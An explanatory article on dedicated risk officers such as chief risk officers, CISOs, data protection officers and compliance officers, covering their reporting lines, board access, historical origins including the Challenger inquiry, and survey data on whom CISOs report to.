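# Dedicated risk officers in firms: reporting lines, escalation duties and board access

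## What is a dedicated risk officer, and why does the reporting line matter?

A dedicated risk officer is a named person whose main job is to identify, assess and report a class of risk that other people's work creates. A bank's lenders create credit risk every time they lend, and the chief risk officer monitors the total. Engineers create security risk when they connect a new system to the internet, and a security chief looks for ways attackers could get in. The officer usually cannot forbid the loan or the system, and mostly provides information about how large a risk has become to somebody who has the power to act on it. Much therefore depends on who hires the officer, who sets the officer's pay and who hears the officer's findings.

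Six posts of this kind are common.

| Post | What the officer watches |
|---|---|
| Chief risk officer (CRO) | All the material risks to the firm taken together; in a bank these include lending, market, operational and reputational risks |
| Chief information security officer (CISO) | Attacks on the firm's computer systems and data, and failures of them |
| Data protection officer (DPO) | Whether the firm handles personal data lawfully |
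| Chief compliance officer (CCO) | Whether the firm obeys the law, its regulators and its own policies |
| Safety officer | Harm to workers, customers or the public from the firm's operations and products |
| Head of internal audit | Whether the firm's controls work, including those that the other five officers run |

Some of these jobs are more firmly defined than others. For banks, *Corporate governance* (2026), a set of guidelines from the Basel Committee of international banking supervisors, describes the CRO's work in detail. The CRO's staff look for new risks, measure the bank's exposure, set up early warnings for breached limits and challenge decisions that add material risk. Article 39 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lists the DPO's duties. The DPO informs and advises the organisation and its employees about their obligations, and monitors whether they comply.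 The scope of the CISO and safety officer roles varies a good deal from firm to firm.

A finance director who also looks after risk is not a dedicated risk officer. The Basel Committee calls this arrangement "dual hatting" and advises against it, but accepts that a small bank may have to combine the roles, provided they are compatible and combining them does not weaken the bank's checks and balances.

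### The board and the chief executive

A company's board of directors supervises its management. According to the Basel Committee, a bank's board has ultimate responsibility for strategy, financial soundness and risk management, and it selects the chief executive, who leads the day-to-day managers. Executive directors also hold management jobs, while non-executive directors do not. Independent directors are non-executives with no other ties that could sway their judgement. Some countries' laws split the board in two, with a supervisory board that has no executive functions, while others let the chief executive chair the board that supervises them.

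Boards delegate some of their work to committees, which are small groups of directors with a written mandate, but the full board remains responsible for it. An audit committee oversees the accounts and the auditors. A risk committee advises the full board on how much risk to accept, oversees the CRO and receives regular reports on breached limits. When a company says that an officer "reports to the board", often only the members of one of these committees read the reports.

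### The three lines

Most large firms describe how they divide work on risk as three lines, or in older texts three lines of defence. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, set out the current general version in a position paper, *The IIA's Three Lines Model* (2020), which it updated in 2024.

People in the first line deliver the firm's products and services and manage the risks involved. The second line supplies expertise, monitors the first line and challenges it. Internal audit, the third line, tests whether both lines' arrangements work, and answers to the board. In a bank, the loan officer who approves a mortgage is in the first line. The risk analyst who notices that the bank now holds too many mortgages in one city is in the second, and the auditor who checks whether the analyst's figures and limits are sound is in the third. The IIA lists compliance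 and information security among the second line's fields, which places the CCO and the CISO there along with the CRO. The work of a DPO or a safety officer normally belongs there too.

The Basel Committee wants second-line staff, who work in risk and compliance, to be independent of the business units. The IIA says these staff are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines, because their advice and challenge form part of management's own decisions. A CRO can therefore be independent of the lending department and still belong to the management team that runs the bank. Internal auditors are more independent of management, and do not provide assurance on any activity that they run or have recently run. When a head of audit has temporarily managed another activity, the IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) require an independent third party to provide the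 assurance on it during the assignment and for 12 months afterwards.

In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals, cited in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022), 75% said that their organisation followed the scheme. Schuett also reports criticisms of it: when several groups are responsible for a risk, each may assume that another is handling it; the extra layers take time and money; and second-line staff often lack the skill to challenge the specialists whose work they oversee. He still thinks the scheme is worth adopting, but he found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk, so its popularity is weak evidence that it works.

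### Functional and administrative lines

A reporting line is the formal relationship that determines who directs, appraises, pays and can remove an officer. Firms often divide it into a functional line, which covers the substance of the officer's work and their appointment, and an administrative line, which covers day-to-day management. In dual reporting, an officer answers both to an executive and to the board or one of its committees.

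Internal audit is the model for dual reporting, a term that comes from the profession's own rules. *Standards Update Mapping new to old*, which compares the IIA's current standards with their predecessors, reproduces an earlier text that described a "dual-reporting relationship" as a way to give the head of audit access to both senior management and the board. Under the current standards, the head of audit reports functionally to the board, which authorises their appointment and any removal. They often report administratively to a member of management, preferably the chief executive, because a high position in the hierarchy makes it easier to challenge senior people.

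Reporting-line labels can hide who controls an officer's pay and budget. The IIA calls for the board to give "input" to senior management on the head of audit's appraisal and pay. The Basel Committee calls for the board or its risk committee to review and approve the CRO's performance, pay and budget. So two officers may both claim a line to the board even though an executive sets one officer's bonus and the directors approve the other's.

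An administrative reporting line can also cause harm by itself. In an example from the IIA, the head of audit reports administratively to the chief financial officer, who also runs the treasury. The head of audit therefore has to audit a department run by their own boss.

### Why the line matters

The reporting line matters partly because of incentives. Suppose a safety officer reports to a head of product whose bonus depends on launching this quarter. The head of product can weaken a warning without lying, by asking for more data, moving the item to next month's agenda, or changing "severe" to "elevated" in the summary. The officer may also tone the warning down before anyone asks, knowing that the head of product writes his appraisal.

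Critics of the three lines model, as summarised by Schuett, argue that risk-takers have historically had incentives to put profit first, and that second-line staff who work too close to them can pick up their attitude to risk. The IIA's list of threats to an auditor's independence includes managers pressing auditors to suppress or change findings, keeping records from them, and cutting the budget until they cannot do the job. These arguments from professional experience show how pressure could work, but not how often it does. Banking supervisors have taken the problem seriously enough to advise that a CRO should have no financial responsibility for any business that earns revenue.

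The reporting line also matters because each person who passes a warning up the firm summarises it, and this would happen even if every manager were honest and indifferent to sales. A manager with forty items and room for five has to drop most of them, and a caveat that filled a page at the bottom of the firm may be half a sentence near the top. The directors are the last to receive these summaries. Schuett points out that non-executive directors work part-time and depend heavily on what the executives tell them. They are therefore badly placed to notice that something is missing.

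### An invented example

Some arithmetic makes the effect of relaying visible. The firm and all the probabilities here are invented.

A safety officer at a manufacturer finds that a part may fail in use. To reach the board, the warning must pass through the head of engineering, the head of product and the chief executive. Each of them relays it intact with probability 0.8, independently of the others; a warning too soft to prompt any action counts as lost. The probability that it reaches the board is

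0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51.

Each manager is fairly reliable, and the board still misses about half of the warnings.

Now give the officer a second channel, a direct route to the chair of the risk committee. It works with probability 0.8, since the officer may hesitate or the chair may fail to see the point. If the two channels are independent, the board misses the warning only when both fail:

1 − (1 − 0.51) × (1 − 0.8) = 0.90.

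The direct route has added 0.39.

That gain depends on the channels being independent. Suppose the head of engineering, the officer's superior, must also approve anything the officer sends to the committee. With probability 0.2, the superior blocks the warning on both routes. With probability 0.8, the superior lets it through. Two managers then remain on the ordinary route, which works with probability 0.64, and the direct route still works with probability 0.8. At least one route succeeds with probability 1 − 0.36 × 0.2 = 0.93, so the overall probability that the warning gets through is 0.8 × 0.93 = 0.74. The second channel now adds 0.23. Even a perfect direct route could not raise the total above 0.8, the chance that the superior lets the warning through.

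The incentive problem makes the difference larger. If a launch deadline cuts the superior's own probability of passing the warning on to 0.5, and nothing else changes, the figures are these:

| Probability that the superior passes the warning on | Management chain alone | With an independent direct channel | With a direct channel that the superior controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
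| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.46 |

If the superior stops being fair-minded, the board loses very little when the second channel is independent, but when the superior controls that channel, the board is worse off than it was with the ordinary chain and a fair-minded superior. A shorter chain also helps. If the officer reported to the chief executive, and only the chief executive stood between the officer and the board, the probability of a warning reaching the board would be 0.8 without a second channel.

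The model leaves out several things, and they do not all affect its result in the same direction. Managers in the same firm tend to judge a warning similarly, so their failures to pass it on are not really independent. If all three always made the same choice, the probability of a warning getting through the chain alone would be 0.8 instead of 0.51, and the case for a second channel would be weaker. Managers also correct mistakes. The IIA advises a head of audit who disagrees with senior management to discuss the matter with them, typically before it goes to the board, so that the directors get an accurate account. A channel that bypasses managers loses their corrections and carries false alarms as readily as true ones.

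The calculation assumes the officer already knows about the faulty part. Schuett relays the observation that second-line staff may not realise they see only what the first line chooses to show them. If the safety officer hears of only half of the serious faults, the best figure in the table falls from 0.90 to 0.45, and a reporting line to the board will not fix that. The officer also needs access to the engineers' records, which is a separate request.

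### A title, a line, a hearing and a decision

Company announcements and job descriptions tend to run together four things that an officer may have in any combination.

A title is the weakest sign that a firm has a dedicated risk officer. The Basel Committee treats a bank's officer as a chief risk officer (CRO), whatever the title, if the officer does the work and meets the independence requirements. A firm can also use "chief" in the title of someone four levels below the chief executive.

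The reporting line decides whose displeasure the officer has to fear. It does not by itself get the officer into the boardroom.

A risk officer needs the right to put a matter before the directors without another manager's permission or editing. In its fuller form, this right includes private sessions with the directors, with no other managers present. The Basel Committee recommends such sessions for chief risk officers, and the Institute of Internal Auditors recommends them for heads of audit. An officer with this right can still report to the head of sales, and may therefore speak freely to the directors one day and discuss next year's salary with the head of sales the next.

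Most risk officers have little power to make decisions. The DPO's listed tasks are to inform, advise and monitor. A CRO influences and challenges, while the business units remain responsible for the risks they take. Some officers have stop authority, the power to halt an activity or withhold an approval it needs, but a decision-making role can compromise the person who holds it. A CRO who sits on a bank's loan approval committee learns early what the bank is taking on, but may later have to criticise a loan he approved. The Basel Committee notes that some banks have found it better to let CROs on these committees veto loans but not approve them.

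## How did these roles and their separate reporting lines develop?

These roles developed in different ways. In the simplest sequence, a firm creates a title, often after a scare, and regulators then decide to whom the holder must report. Later, regulators protect the holder against the employer or make the holder personally liable for failures. The American finance and security posts began as titles that firms created. For the data protection officer, a West German law of 1977 established the post, its reporting line and its protection all at once. NASA, the US space agency, employed safety staff for years before they stopped reporting to the engineers whose work they checked.

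### Chief risk officers, from 1993

James Lam became chief risk officer of GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric, in 1993. According to *Organizational responses to risk* (2009), a book chapter on the rise of the post, most people accept that he was the first to hold the title formally. Lam took the idea from the chief information officer (CIO), the executive who runs a firm's computing. In Insurance Business' *A risk manager’s rise to the C-suite and the boardroom*, he recalls proposing the title himself and putting it on his business card. Much of the evidence that he was first comes from Lam himself, whom the chapter also cites, and other firms may well have had somebody doing similar work under a different title.

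GE Capital had hired Lam to set up a new capital markets business, according to *Rise of the chief risk officer*, an undated trade article in The CFO. Accounts of his appointment as chief risk officer (CRO) mention no disaster at the company. American financial firms led the way in copying the post in the mid-1990s, and by the time of the article 200 companies worldwide had a CRO at what it calls board level. Lam attributed the growth partly to pressure from shareholders.

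These early CROs had no settled place in the firm. *Organizational responses to risk* describes them competing for precedence with internal auditors, insurance specialists and credit controllers. Having "chief" in their title presumably helped. Banking supervisors gave the CRO's independence serious attention only after the 2008 financial crisis, about fifteen years after Lam took the title. The Basel Committee's current guidelines continue that work.

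### Chief information security officers, from 1995

The American bank Citicorp hired the first chief information security officer (CISO) after a theft. In June 1994 it discovered that intruders had broken into the system its corporate customers used to move money between accounts. SecurityWeek's *CISO Conversations* interview with Steve Katz puts the illegal transfers at around $11 million, of which the thieves kept $400,000. Citicorp did not disclose the theft, but the story came out when the FBI sought the extradition of its main suspect, Vladimir Levin. The board expected serious damage to the bank's reputation and told the chief executive to recruit a security executive.

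Katz was running security at a rival bank, Morgan Guaranty. *First CISO Steve Katz Passes Away* (2023), an obituary from ISC2, a professional body for security specialists, quotes him on a recruiter's call in early 1995 about a job whose title nobody had used before. He told Morgan (2020), in *Backstory Of The World’s First Chief Information Security Officer*, that his new employers offered him a blank cheque. After signing, he learned that they would announce the hack a month into his tenure. He spent his first weeks visiting Citicorp's 20 biggest customers to explain what had happened, and according to SecurityWeek, the bank lost none of them.

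Before he had the title, Katz was a department head at Morgan Guaranty, where he once had to explain computer viruses to board directors who had never heard of them. He asked them to imagine a trading screen on which the fives turned into eights and the threes into zeros. They immediately approved $400,000 for anti-virus software.

As other firms created CISO posts, many put them under the CIO. This was still the most common arrangement when SecurityWeek interviewed Katz, who thought it was the root of the problem. A CIO's job is to bring in new systems, which often weakens security, and a CIO who finds the CISO in the way can fire the CISO. Katz wanted the CISO to report to the CRO, if not to the chief executive. CISOs may have ended up under CIOs partly because the CIO role was older. ISACA's *From Humble Beginnings* points out that companies had defined that role in the early 1980s. CIOs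 were therefore already in charge of the computers when the first CISOs arrived a decade later.

Katz liked to tell of a CIO who threatened to fire him for opposing a new system. Katz said that was fine, but he would speak to the board first, and the CIO would have to explain to the directors why he had refused Katz's advice. SecurityWeek warns that the story may be apocryphal. In it, Katz's access to the directors partly made up for a bad reporting line, and that access seems to have depended more on his nerve and reputation than on any rule.

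The CISO's history fits the first step of the simple account but complicates the second. Katz, the first CISO, was recruited at the board's request, but later CISOs at other firms often held lower positions. A firm that creates a post voluntarily can also move it. The evidence for this decline comes mostly from Katz himself, who was not neutral on the question.

### Privacy officers: American titles and a German statute

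American companies began appointing chief privacy officers around 2000. *Raymond Everett, CIPP/US, CIPM, FIP*, a profile from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), names Everett as one of the first, in 1999. IBM announced Harriet Pearson's appointment on 29 November 2000, in a statement forwarded by the mailing list Politech (2000). Bryant, in *A conversation with privacy pioneer Harriet Pearson*, calls her the first at a Fortune 500 company. At about the same time, Marshall, in *The Emerging CPO*, cited a research firm's count of roughly 100 online companies with such an officer. He describes the posts as "board-level" but doesn't specify whether any of the officers ever met the directors.

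Computerworld's *IBM joins chief privacy officer trend* reported that the public was angry about what websites did with personal data, and that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was pressing for privacy regulation after a survey of 355 websites. No single accident prompted the trend. Pearson had held public-policy jobs at IBM since 1993, and the company described her new task as strengthening consumer privacy. Companies probably also hoped to show legislators that they could protect privacy themselves.

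West Germany had taken a different approach more than twenty years earlier. The state of Hesse passed the world's first data protection law in 1970. *The German Federal Data Protection Act of 1977* (Riccardi, 1983) reports that as late as 1971 the federal government's official position was that existing laws, of which there were at least 130, protected privacy well enough. By 1973 the government had changed its mind and sent parliament a bill, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Schutz vor Mißbrauch personenbezogener Daten bei der Datenverarbeitung* (1973), in which it warned that computers could gather and supply information so quickly that private life would shrink. The two houses argued over the bill for more than three years. Riccardi found that even its supporters called the result only an acceptable compromise.

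The Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zum Schutz vor Mißbrauch personenbezogener Daten bei der Datenverarbeitung* (1977), the act as the federal law gazette printed it, contains a remarkably complete version of the post. A firm that processed personal data automatically, and normally had at least five employees permanently on that work, had to appoint a data protection officer in writing within a month of starting. For processing by other means the threshold was twenty employees. The officer had to be expert and reliable. Section 28 then placed the officer directly under the owner, the managing director or the *Vorstand*, and added two guarantees:

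- nobody could instruct the officer on how to apply expertise in data protection;
- the firm could not put the officer at a disadvantage for doing the job.

The *Vorstand* is the management board of a German company. The act gave the officer no reporting line to the supervisory board above the *Vorstand*, but in doubtful cases the officer could go outside the firm to the public supervisory authority, which had to help.

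A firm that deliberately or negligently failed to appoint a data protection officer risked a fine of up to 50,000 Deutschmarks. The act set no fine for an officer who did the job badly, even though section 29 required the officer to ensure that the firm complied with data protection law. Data protection officers today have the lighter duty of informing, advising and monitoring.

In Germany, the legislature took all three steps at once, whereas no statute established Lam's or Katz's role. The publisher Datakontext notes that the later European rules were partly based on German legislation, which is why Germany could keep its basic design when it revised the act in 2001 to fit a European directive. BvD's *The BDSG as an important legal basis for the data protection officer* explains that the General Data Protection Regulation has governed the DPO's work across the European Union since 2018,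 alongside national law in Germany. An American multinational that had voluntarily appointed a privacy chief around 2000 could therefore be subject in Europe to rules partly based on a German law that predated the title.

### Compliance officers and the 1991 sentencing guidelines

A third method, between the German order to appoint an officer and the American habit of leaving the decision to the firm, is to give firms a financial incentive to appoint one. On 1 November 1991, guidelines took effect in the United States for federal judges who sentence companies and other organisations. The US Sentencing Commission, which wrote them, had studied the question for several years, according to Jackson and Grilli in *The History of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*.

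A court cannot imprison a company, but it can fine one and use the size of the fine as leverage. *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (2022), the U.S. Sentencing Commission's review of the guidelines' first thirty years, lists among their main innovations an incentive for organisations to police themselves and a description of an effective compliance and ethics programme. A firm could later use that description to demonstrate its efforts. Firms planning for possible prosecution now had a financial reason to run such a programme, which needed someone in charge.

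This is weaker than the German act because a firm that expects never to face a federal judge can ignore it. A firm that wants the benefit has reason to produce whatever looks good in court, which may not be a compliance officer whom the managers listen to. The Commission has since made two substantive changes to its list of what an effective programme contains. It regards its own list as the "gold standard" for designing and judging programmes.

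Compliance developed more like the German case than Lam's, in that the law came first. But the law described a programme and left the firm to decide whether having one was worth the money.

### Safety staff at NASA, 1986

The best-documented case for a separate reporting line comes from a government agency. On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission after its chairman, titled one chapter of its report "The Silent Safety Program".

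The commission investigating the Challenger accident heard many hours of testimony before its members realised that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. The evening before the launch, managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center held a teleconference with Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, and nobody thought to invite a safety representative. The team that made the key decisions during the countdown had no safety representative either.

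Reporting lines were part of the explanation. Marshall's director of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw the development of shuttle hardware. At the Kennedy Space Center, most safety offices reported to the supervisors responsible for getting the shuttle ready to fly. NASA's chief engineer, at headquarters, was responsible for safety overall and had a staff of 20. One of them spent 25% of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent 10%.

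As a result, nobody in the safety organisation plotted the trend in O-ring problems. In the type of joint that later failed, engineers found one case over the first nine flights. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last, more than half of the missions had problems. Marshall's quality director told the Commission afterwards that once you assembled the figures properly, "the data just jumps off the page at you". NASA had also classed the joint since 1982 as a part with no effective backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle, but most of the problem reports still listed it as having one. The problem-tracking system still contained this error five weeks after the accident.

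A different reporting line might have prevented less of this than the chapter's tone suggests. NASA had allowed the safety workforce at Marshall to shrink after it declared the shuttle "operational" in 1982, even as the number of flights rose. An independent office with too few people would also have missed things. NASA also had outside advice from the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress had set up after the Apollo fire of 1967, but the Commission found no sign that the panel had ever looked into the booster joint.

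One episode fits the theory particularly badly. In 1983 the programme managers at the Johnson Space Center stopped requiring the project offices below them to report most problems and trends, and so lost track of safety issues at Marshall. Johnson's own director of safety, reliability and quality assurance had submitted the change, and later said he had wanted to streamline a system that was no longer productive.

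The Commission nonetheless recommended a new safety office under an associate administrator who would be independent of the agency's other programmes and report directly to NASA's head, the Administrator. NASA created the office, appointed George Rodney from the aerospace company Martin Marietta to run it, and abolished the chief engineer's office. It also planned to enlarge the civil-service safety workforce by about 24% in 1987. Each centre got a safety director who reported to the centre's head. Marshall and Kennedy moved their quality staff out of engineering and into an arrangement like the one already in place at Johnson, whose safety director had proposed cutting the reports. NASA also opened a separate channel for employees and contractors to raise concerns with an independent agent if they got no response through the normal route.

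NASA staff had done safety work long before the agency had a senior safety title, and an accident inquiry led to both the title and its reporting line. Because NASA has no board of directors, the officer reported to the Administrator, the agency's chief executive, who was also responsible for launching shuttles. In 2003, after the loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, investigators again called for an independent safety organisation.

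## To whom do risk officers report?

Every reporting line leaves some conflict of interest, because anyone senior enough to fund a risk officer and give them a hearing also has plans the officer may need to criticise. At NASA, for example, the safety chief's superior was also in charge of launches. A general counsel, the firm's top lawyer, rarely builds computer systems and so has little to fear from a security chief's findings, but may have approved the sales contract that worries the compliance officer.

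Six lines are common. The entries below are deductions from what each superior does all day; nobody has measured them.

| The officer reports to | Information | Budget | Standing | Remaining conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Early news of strategy | A direct request to the person who settles budgets | Equal of the other department heads | The officer must question the superior's own decisions |
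| Technology chief | Engineers' plans and systems | A share of a large budget, in competition with new systems | Good among engineers, lower among other executives | The superior's projects create the risk |
| General counsel | Lawsuits, investigations and new laws | A share of the legal department's money | Borrowed from a lawyer whom the directors consult | The superior defends the firm and may have approved the conduct |
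| Finance chief | Accounts and forecasts | Close contact with the person who allocates money | Strong in any argument about cost | The superior has financial targets and may run a department that the officer watches |
| Board alone | The directors' concerns, but little daily news | Directors can insist on funds that managers must then release | High, and independent of any one executive | The directors approved the strategy and have little time |
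| An executive and the board | Both of the above | The executive proposes and the directors can object | High, if the directors use their line | The two may disagree, and the executive is there every day |

### The chief executive

When a risk officer reports to the chief executive, there is no manager in between who could soften a warning. Matt Comyns, co-founder of the recruitment firm Artico Search, says colleagues also respond better to a security executive of their own rank than to someone several layers down. Comyns has an interest in saying so because he recruits such executives, but the claim is plausible.

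Few chief information security officers (CISOs) in large companies report to the chief executive. Hitch Partners' *2026 Global CISO Leadership Report* (2026), another recruiter's survey, of more than 625 security leaders, found that 32% of CISOs reported to the chief executive in companies with fewer than 500 employees, compared with 3% in those with more than 10,000. The share reporting to the chief information officer was 7% in the smaller companies and 47% in the larger ones. A company with 300 staff has few layers of management between the chief executive and anyone else. Some large firms have the CISO report to the chief executive temporarily, after a security breach or during a big merger, and then presumably move the CISO back down.

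A reporting line to the chief executive works worst when the chief executive is the source of the risk. He can overrule the risk officer in private, and an officer without some access to the directors cannot take the matter further.

### The technology chief

Steve Katz, the first CISO, thought reporting to the CIO was the root of the problem, and most CISOs still report to a technology executive. The advisory firm IANS and Artico Search surveyed 662 CISOs between April and November 2025. IANS's announcement of the results, *2026 Report Finds Executive-Level CISO Titles More Prevalent than Ever* (Hildreth, 2026), puts the share who report into IT at 64%. The other 36% report to business leaders such as the chief executive, the chief operating officer, the general counsel or the CRO.

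Seniority makes a large difference. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISO Role Reaches “Inflexion Point” With Executive-Level Titles* gives the mix: 46% of the respondents held executive titles, 27% were vice-presidents and 27% were directors, which here means a grade of manager and not a seat on the board. Executive-level CISOs were twice as likely as vice-presidents to report to business leaders, and three times as likely as directors, according to TechTarget's *Majority of CISOs now hold executive-level titles, IANS reports*. If *x* is the share of executive-level CISOs outside IT, the published figures imply

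0.46*x* + 0.27(*x*/2) + 0.27(*x*/3) = 0.36,

so *x* is about 53%. The same sum puts about 26% of vice-presidents and 18% of directors outside IT. These are rough values, since "twice" and "three times" are round numbers.

Reporting lines also vary with firm size. Hunt Scanlon (2026) reports that 44% of executive-level CISOs sit outside IT in companies with over $1 billion in revenue, against 64% in smaller ones. (This figure is unrelated to the 64% of all CISOs who report into IT.) The higher share in smaller companies is weak evidence that they value independence more, because their hierarchies are flat and they sometimes give senior titles to make up for lower pay.

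At the large companies, the share of CISOs with executive titles rose from 33% in 2023 to 47% in 2025. A company may promote its CISO without changing the reporting line. If it also moves the post out of IT, both changes may result from a recent decision to take security seriously, rather than the promotion causing the move.

One advantage of reporting into IT is that a security chief who works beside the engineers hears about a new system while they are still designing it. In the IANS survey, 91% of CISOs met the CIO or chief technology officer (CTO) one to one at least monthly, and 54% met the head of legal that often. They mostly met the chief executive and finance chief quarterly or as needed. The reporting line must explain part of this pattern, since people meet with their own bosses. A CISO who moved out of IT would need another way to keep up with the engineers.

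A chief information security officer (CISO) who reports to the chief information officer (CIO) loses a fair chance at money and time for security work. Suppose the CIO has one budget for both IT projects and security, and a new payments system is already six weeks late. Another round of security tests would delay it further. The CIO has a reason to skip the tests, because the CIO gets the credit for delivering the system, while the harm from skipping them may never occur or may occur after the CIO has left.

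The survey has several limits:

- The respondents are North American.
- The data come from a study of CISOs' pay and budgets, by a firm that advises CISOs and a firm that recruits them. Nearly seven in ten respondents were open to changing jobs within a year, and a recruiter's pay survey may well attract people who are thinking of leaving.
- Companies without a CISO do not appear at all, so the figures describe CISOs and not companies in general.

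Hitch Partners' sample is 93% North American and has some of the same weaknesses. Its more detailed breakdown seems to cover only private companies: 30% of CISOs report to the CTO or head of engineering, 22% to the CIO, 16% to the chief executive, and 10% each to the finance chief and the general counsel. In total, 52% report to a technology chief. At publicly listed companies, 34% report to the CIO.

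The two recruiters' accounts differ on how reporting lines are changing. IANS and Artico describe a slow shift away from IT, led by executive-level CISOs at big companies. Hitch Partners found more private-company CISOs under the CTO than a year earlier and concluded that security is becoming part of engineering. Both may be right about their own respondents. The evidence that most CISOs report to a technology chief is stronger than the evidence for either trend.

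### "Reports to" and "interacts with"

One widely repeated figure seemed to contradict these surveys. Splunk, which sells security software, stated in the first version of *The CISO Report* (2025) that 82% of CISOs "report directly" to the chief executive. On 21 February 2025 Splunk changed the wording to "interact directly" and added that the earlier version had also used a 2023 figure that was not applicable.

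News sites had already repeated the original wording. ITPro's *CISOs are gaining more influence in the boardroom, and it’s about time* described a huge increase from 47% in 2023. Help Net Security's *Nearly half of CISOs now report to CEOs, showing their rising influence* gives the figure as 82% in its text, despite the "nearly half" in its headline.

The two verbs mean very different things. A CISO who briefs the chief executive every quarter but is appraised by the CIO counts towards both Splunk's corrected 82% and IANS's 64%. The correction removes the apparent contradiction, but it also leaves no evidence from Splunk that CISOs had moved out of IT.

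MSSP Alert's *CISOs Rise in Rank as Cyber Risk Reaches the Boardroom* is similarly confusing. It gives both the IANS figure of 64% and an IBM figure that 47% of CISOs report directly to their chief executives. These add up to 111%, so they could describe the same population only if many CISOs had two superiors. Some CISOs do have a secondary, often informal, reporting relationship, which companies call a "dotted line", and IANS and Artico say it often matters as much as the formal one. A survey that allows only one answer will miss it. Readers of any such percentage therefore need to know whether the question was about who appraises the CISO, who meets the CISO regularly, or who is above the CISO on the organization chart.

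### The general counsel and the finance chief

Compliance officers have long argued over whether the chief compliance officer (CCO) should report to the general counsel. There is a decent case for this arrangement. Most compliance questions are about what the law requires, and separate legal and compliance departments may give a sales manager different answers. The general counsel already attends the meetings where executives make big decisions, and hears about lawsuits and investigations first. The arrangement also saves a small firm a senior salary. In the United States, attorney-client privilege lets a client keep confidential exchanges with a lawyer about legal advice out of an opponent's hands, and an investigation is easier to protect this way when lawyers direct it.

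Legal privilege is a weaker reason than it seems for having the chief compliance officer (CCO) report to the general counsel. Privilege depends on the purpose of a communication, so a memo does not become legal advice just because its author reports to a lawyer. A CCO who reports to someone else can still seek privilege for a particular investigation by asking counsel to direct it.

The case against having the chief compliance officer (CCO) report to the general counsel is that their jobs can conflict. Suppose a hospital's CCO discovers that it has been charging the government for treatments it did not give. The CCO will want to stop the charges, find out how far back they go and tell the directors. The general counsel has to consider how each of those steps would look in court, and may advise the hospital to write less down or wait. Both are doing their jobs properly, but if the general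 counsel also writes the CCO's appraisal and edits the CCO's reports, the directors are likely to hear only the lawyer's view. The problem is worse if the general counsel approved the billing arrangement.

In November 2023, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) advised firmly against having compliance officers report to the general counsel. Its *General Compliance Program Guidance*, which is voluntary and non-binding, recommends that the officer report either to the chief executive, with independent access to the board, or to the board itself. The officer "should not lead or report to the entity’s legal or financial functions", a phrase that HHS OIG printed in bold. The officer also should not give legal or financial advice, or supervise anyone who does.

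JD Supra traces the office's push to separate the two functions to the 1990s. Hall Render's *OIG Issues Highly Anticipated General Compliance Program Guidance* (2023) explains that the office had previously set stricter terms for organisations under a corporate integrity agreement, the commitments a health care firm makes after it gets into trouble with federal programmes. In 2023, the office extended its advice on the reporting line to every health care organisation.

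The passage delighted compliance officers. Radical Compliance's *OIG’s Big Boost for CCO Independence* called it a big deal, and a writer in Compliance Today (2024) welcomed it after hearing increasingly often of firms pushing compliance leaders beneath the general counsel. A consultancy's article, *Compliance Officers Should be Independent of Legal Counsel*, says that legal counsel oversees the compliance officer in 15% of organisations. All three write for or sell to the compliance profession, which gains status from the change. The inspector general has no such stake, but supports the guidance with an argument about conflicting duties and gives no figures on whether compliance departments separate from legal catch more fraud.

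The argument is still persuasive for health care, where a compliance failure is often a legal liability that counsel must defend. It is weaker for a CISO. A general counsel may want to keep a break-in quiet, but usually has no project that the CISO's warnings would delay.

Reporting to the finance chief can create a similar conflict. HHS OIG understandably objects to this line for compliance officers, since a hospital's finance department often handles the bills they check for accuracy. A bank's CRO who reports to a finance chief in charge of the treasury may have the same problem as the head of audit in the IIA's example. British regulators still accept this line for CROs, as long as they are also accountable to the board. The finance chief can give any officer quick access to funding, but will tend to see controls as a cost.

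### The data protection officer's other duties

Under Article 38(3) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the data protection officer (DPO) reports directly to the highest level of management. The organisation must make sure that nobody instructs the DPO on how to do the job, and it may not dismiss or penalise the DPO for doing it.

This reporting line is odd because the superior hears the officer's findings but cannot direct the work. On the natural reading, it also leads to management, as under the German act of 1977, and not to a supervisory board.

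Under Article 38(6), a DPO may do other work if it causes no conflict of interests. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this condition in *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023). FC had worked for the German company X-FAB since 1993 and chaired its works council, which represents the employees. In June 2015, X-FAB, its parent company and the parent's other German subsidiaries each appointed him as their DPO. They removed him in December 2017 at the request of the data protection authority in the state of Thuringia, and repeated the dismissal on 25 May 2018, by which time the GDPR applied.

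FC sued to keep the post. X-FAB argued that nobody could properly be both DPO and chair of the works council. FC won in the first two courts, and X-FAB appealed to Germany's Federal Labour Court, which put several questions to the CJEU.

The CJEU held that the GDPR allows a DPO to hold a second job in the same organisation, but the DPO cannot have duties that involve "determining the objectives and methods of processing personal data". A DPO must independently review how the organisation handles personal data, and an officer with such duties would be reviewing his own decisions. The national court must decide case by case whether a job involves such duties, considering the organisation's structure, its policies and the other circumstances. The CJEU did not decide whether FC's two posts conflicted. It also held that Germany may protect DPOs from dismissal more strongly than the GDPR does,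 provided that a firm can still remove one who has a conflict of interest.

Some common arrangements will fail the test. *Two hats, many clashes*, a note on the case by the law firm Matheson, gives the example of a DPO who is also the chief operating officer or CTO, which it says is a regular arrangement in Irish and multinational businesses. A CTO who serves as DPO may well report to the chief executive, in line with Article 38(3), and still fail the test, because a CTO makes many of the decisions about data that a DPO has to check.

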